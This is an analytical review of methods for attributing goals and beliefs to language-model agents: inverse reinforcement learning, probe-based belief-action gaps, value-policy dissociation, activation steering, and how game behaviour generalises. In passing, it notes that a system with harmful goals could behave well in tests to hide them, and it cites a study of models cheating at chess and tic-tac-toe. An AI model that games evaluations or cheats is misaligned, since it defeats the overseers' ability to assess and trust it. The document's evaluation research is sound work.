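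Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same agent under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. A small case shows why. Suppose LEFT and RIGHT each bring one reward now and another one step later, after which the game ends, and set λ to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent goes LEFT 73 per cent of the time. The log of the odds is then 1, so

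(advantage of LEFT now) + 0.9 × (advantage of LEFT later) = 1.

LEFT might bring 1 more now and nothing extra later, or nothing extra now and 1.11 more later. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same agent goes LEFT 55 per cent of the time. The log-odds are 0.2, which gives a second equation with 0.5 in place of 0.9. Solving the two equations shows that LEFT brings 0.8 less now and 2 more later.

A prompt can state that the game continues after each move with probability 0.9 or 0.5, which substitutes for a discount factor because nobody can set a language model's directly. The same equations apply if the agent weighs later rewards by that probability. With 385 calls at each probability, the interval for the later advantage would run from about 1.25 to 2.75, so the reward would remain fairly uncertain even with a perfectly chosen pair of tests.

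### New states and different pay-offs

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that an observer who can choose the environments can eliminate the ambiguity between rewards that explain the same behaviour, in some cases with only a few environments. The altered grids in the table apply this result. States are useful when the remaining explanations predict different moves in them. A researcher can find these states before making any model calls by writing down each explanation's prediction for every candidate state.

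Changing the pay-offs makes it possible to measure how strongly an agent prefers the goal. For example, the goal could be worth 10 points and lie to the right, with a coin worth c points at the same distance to the left, and the agent could be allowed to collect only one of them. As c increases, an agent that maximises points switches from right to left at c = 10. An agent that switches at c = 14 treats the goal as if it were worth 4 extra points, and an agent that goes right out of habit never switches. Gerson and Aditya's hint prices worked in much the same way.

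These methods rest on strong assumptions. Arghal and colleagues argue that a behavioural experiment can identify a goal, even in principle, only if the agent sees the whole situation, maximises its utility and carries its goal over perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

The softmax assumption can mislead here because part of an agent's randomness comes from its decoding settings. For an agent that answers with one token, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds between any two moves. Someone who kept λ fixed would conclude that the agent now cared twice as much about the difference between them, although only the temperature had changed.

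### The belief-action gap

Internal measurements might separate what an agent wants from what it believes. Okcu and colleagues tried this on the 200 games and 3,194 decisions they recorded in the key-and-door grid. They used probes to estimate the agent's belief (a probability for each possible state) and inverse reinforcement learning to estimate a value for each state. Their value model predicts the agent's choice with a softmax over the values of the four states its moves would lead to.

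The regret of an action is the value of the best available next state minus the value of the state the action leads to. Okcu and colleagues average this regret over the estimated belief and split the result into two parts. The first, the belief-action gap, is the expected value lost by not taking the best single action under that belief. The second, the value of knowing the state, is the further gain from learning the true state before acting.

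Suppose the belief gives state A probability 0.7 and state B probability 0.3. UP is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, while RIGHT is worth 0 in A and 1 in B. The agent goes RIGHT, which has an expected value of 0.3, or 0.4 less than UP's 0.7. Knowing the state would guarantee a value of 1, which is 0.3 more than UP's expected value. The expected regret of going RIGHT is the sum of these two differences, 0.7.

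Okcu and colleagues made these calculations twice for each decision, once for the move the agent was forced to make before any reasoning and once for the move it made after reasoning.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief, nats | 1.494 | 2.085 |

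After reasoning, the gap was over two fifths smaller, but the decoded belief was more diffuse. On states outside their training data, the probes correctly identified the agent's exact cell 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

A probe that spreads its probability over more states could produce the same pattern by itself. If the belief in the example changes from 0.7 and 0.3 to an even split while the agent still goes RIGHT, the gap drops from 0.4 to 0 and the value of knowing the state rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Averaging over more states tends to bring the actions' estimated values closer together, so choosing the wrong action loses less. The agent also sees the whole grid at every step, so the extra uncertainty may be in the probe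 rather than the agent. The entropy rises even among the 2,465 decisions in which every probe was right both times. Repeating the calculation with random moves in place of the agent's would show how much of the fall is unrelated to its choices.

The value model is the weaker part of the measurement. On held-out states it predicted 29.2 per cent of the moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, compared with 25 per cent for guessing evenly among four moves. The formula records a gap whenever the value model ranks another move above the agent's under the estimated belief. A value model that mispredicts more than half of the moves will therefore produce gaps even for an agent that acts perfectly on its beliefs and actual preferences.

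The model may fit poorly partly because it gives each state a single value. Suppose an agent always walks clockwise around a block of four cells, numbered clockwise from 1 to 4. It prefers cell 2 over cell 4 when it is in cell 1, but cell 4 over cell 2 when it is in cell 3. No single set of cell values allows both preferences, so the model can't represent this behavior.

In a separate experiment on a four-room grid, Okcu and colleagues trained the model on the planner's best moves instead of the agent's, and accuracy rose from 45.4 to 96.0 per cent. They take this to mean that the activations contain a clearer ordering of good moves than the agent's behaviour shows. The result shows that the activations carry the information needed to rank the moves, but not that the agent ranks them that way. Okcu and colleagues say that the method recovers an inferred preference structure, not the model's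 true values. The decomposition is a sound way to define the gap, but 0.467 and 0.268 are not yet reliable measurements of it.

The agent's own reports provide simpler evidence. In three cases where the agent chose to move into a wall, the model correctly said in a separate call that the way was blocked. Three selected failures can't show how common this is, and the separate question may have drawn out information that the original decision didn't use. Reports also need to be sampled repeatedly. On 33 states linked to failures, single greedy answers about whether the key was in a neighbouring cell were right 67.4 per cent of the time, compared with 97.0 per cent for the most common of ten sampled answers.

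### Beliefs about other players

In a game against an opponent, an agent can have beliefs about something definite, such as how often the opponent plays A. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on three kinds of game. In repeated two-by-two matrix games, the opponent followed a fixed random strategy. In Generalized Kuhn Poker, three players each held one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. In The Chameleon, four players gave one-word clues about a secret word that one of them didn't know, then voted on which player that was.

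Sobotka and colleagues compared what probes could decode from the models' activations with what the models answered when asked. The probes were more accurate in four of five tests. The exception was the secret-word test, for which the researchers had to use a cruder probe. They call the decoded information an internal belief, but state that this definition doesn't assume the model uses the information.

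Over time the decoded beliefs also responded less well to new evidence. Sobotka and colleagues correlated each change in belief with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. The correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two.

To measure the second link, from beliefs to actions, researchers computed the best reply to each decoded belief in 1,000 matrix games. The best reply would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95 per cent of the games. That percentage overstates the problem, because a best reply beats any mixture of moves, even if only slightly. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's own play covered 34.4 per cent of the distance between random and perfect play, while best replies to its decoded beliefs would have covered about 97 per cent.

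Much of this failure is visible without probes. Estimating the opponent's strategy takes little more than counting past moves, and a simple predictor trained on the information in the prompt did it nearly as well as the probe. The payoff result therefore shows that the models did worse than a player who counted those moves and played the best reply. The models also favoured the letter A. They often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best reply, but when B was the best reply, its probability was much lower and varied widely. When the labels were swapped, the preference followed the letter rather than the position in the list.

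The verdict is less clear because the prompt mentioned that players might adapt their strategies, which gives an agent some reason not to treat past frequencies as permanent. The prompt also required agents to answer with only a single letter, so the results may not carry over to agents that reason before answering. Sobotka and colleagues found that the gap largely closed for GPT-5.4 mini with two actions but reopened with three.

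The paper's sample prompt contains a cleaner test of whether the agent pursues points. In that game, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4. Because B is better whatever the opponent does, no belief about the opponent can justify choosing A. Sampling such games first would reveal failures to pursue points before beliefs enter the analysis.

### Values that a probe can read but the agent doesn't follow

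Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, asked whether agents that choose badly still represent which action is better. They tested two Qwen2.5 models and gpt-oss-20b in a partly visible five-by-five grid and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In the grid, an action's value was the remaining distance to the goal on the part of the map seen so far, with unseen cells treated as open. In WebShop, they sampled 48 actions from each selected state to find which products the agent might click, then ran 40 continuations after each click and averaged the final rewards.

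| Share of decision states, per cent | Grid | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right, policy wrong | 34.2 to 58.3 | 39.8 to 43.9 |
| Probe wrong, policy right | 0.1 to 1.8 | 8.3 to 12.7 |

Luo and colleagues call this mismatch value-policy dissociation. Some asymmetry is unsurprising, because they trained the probe to give the right answer and didn't train the agent. In the grid, the prompt contained the known map, so the probe may partly be computing its answer from a copy of the map that the agent never turned into values. The WebShop result is harder to explain this way. The policy favoured the better product in only about half of cases, but the probe was right in more than 80 per cent.

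A stronger test is to change the activations and see whether the moves change. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe reads had limited and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues then learned a different edit from how activations naturally differ when one action becomes better than another. Using this edit during play raised the smaller Qwen model's success on 100 grids from 14 to 30 per cent, and the larger one's average WebShop reward from 0.358 to 0.452. The other two models gained 6 and 9 points on the grids, which is small for 100 maps. The steered grid runs also replaced moves into known obstacles with the best-scored valid move. Some of the grid gain may come from that replacement, unless the unsteered runs used it too.

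Okcu and colleagues had less success with similar edits. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Sobotka and colleagues moved play towards the intended belief in about 70 per cent of matrix games, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. A probe that reads a belief or value accurately therefore may not have found what determines the action.

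### Prediction and attribution

The sampled frequencies are enough to predict what the agent will do in a sampled state, without attributing a goal to it. Attributing a goal becomes useful in states that nobody has sampled, where it replaces a long table of frequencies with a short rule. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, defend attributing beliefs and goals for this purpose, but they also derive bounds on how well behavioural data can predict an agent in a new environment. These bounds apply even to an agent guided by a model of the world.

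*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) shows that past behaviour can fail to reveal an agent's preferences. It describes a network trained to predict the behaviour of simulated grid agents from their past moves. Some agents were blind, so their preferences among objects never affected their routes, and the network fell back on what it expected of agents in general. The missing information doesn't affect predictions while the agents stay blind, but if they gain sight, two agents with identical records may go to different objects.

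The best argument for internal evidence is that several explanations can fit the same behaviour. Arghal and colleagues add that an agent may fail a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and that a system with harmful goals could behave well in a test when doing so serves those goals. More samples from the same test would not expose such a system. Current internal measurements have the same kind of problem, because several explanations also fit a probe's output, including one in which the model never uses the information the probe reads.

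Sampled behaviour is therefore enough to predict an agent's moves near the sampled states, but attributing a goal to the agent requires more evidence. That evidence can also be behavioural: a researcher can state the goal, derive its predictions for new states, and then sample those states. Internal measurements help if they predict the new moves better than the earlier counts do, or if editing the measured internal states changes the moves as intended. Luo and colleagues' transport edit partly meets the second standard, while the belief-action gap has not yet met either.

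Some researchers avoid the issue by using words like "intent" in a limited sense. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses an "intent recogniser" to find which known strategies best explain an agent's game record, but states that such behaviour does not reflect genuine intentions or goals. This convention is reasonable as long as later work does not cite the label as a finding about what the agent wants.

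### From a toy game to other situations

A policy sampled in a toy game predicts behaviour elsewhere only if something stable carries over, and there is little evidence that it does. The appendix to *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reviews earlier findings that changing the story around a game can dramatically change a model's strategy, even when the pay-offs stay the same. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this systematically by changing only the descriptions of seven kinds of one-shot economic task and sampling repeated answers to each version. A policy that changes with the description is unlikely to predict behaviour in a real negotiation, where the pay-offs differ too.

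Generalizing from one game to another is a larger step. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) noted that nobody had tested whether a model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma also trusts a partner with money or makes fair offers. Gerson and Aditya provide one small positive example, in which the same model was the most inclined to cheat in both chess and tic-tac-toe. But the two games had the same hints, penalties and opportunities to cheat.

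Even within a single game, the first move may be a poor guide to the rest. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared models with people and found that their behaviour agreed at the start but diverged as it developed. In a public-goods game, players pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone, and people's contributions usually decline over the rounds. Only one of the twelve models reproduced this decline. A simple rule that matches what others give also reproduced it in the same environment, with contributions falling from 48 to 7 per cent of each player's endowment, so the set-up did not prevent it. A researcher who sampled only the first round would have missed this difference between models and people.

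Faulty software can also make a model appear to have a trait that carries over from one game to another. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first release, which had counted the parser's default moves as choices and whose data could not show whether different strategic measures were correlated. If the default is "cooperate" in every game, a model that often runs out of tokens before it answers will look cooperative in all of them, and the correlation between games will look like evidence of a general trait.

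A direct test would be to sample many models in both the toy game and the situation of interest, then check whether the models that cooperate more in one also cooperate more in the other. This requires more models than most studies include. With twelve models, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.83, and models from the same developer are not independent cases. For a single deployed agent, it usually takes less work to save prompts from the real task and sample the agent's responses to those.
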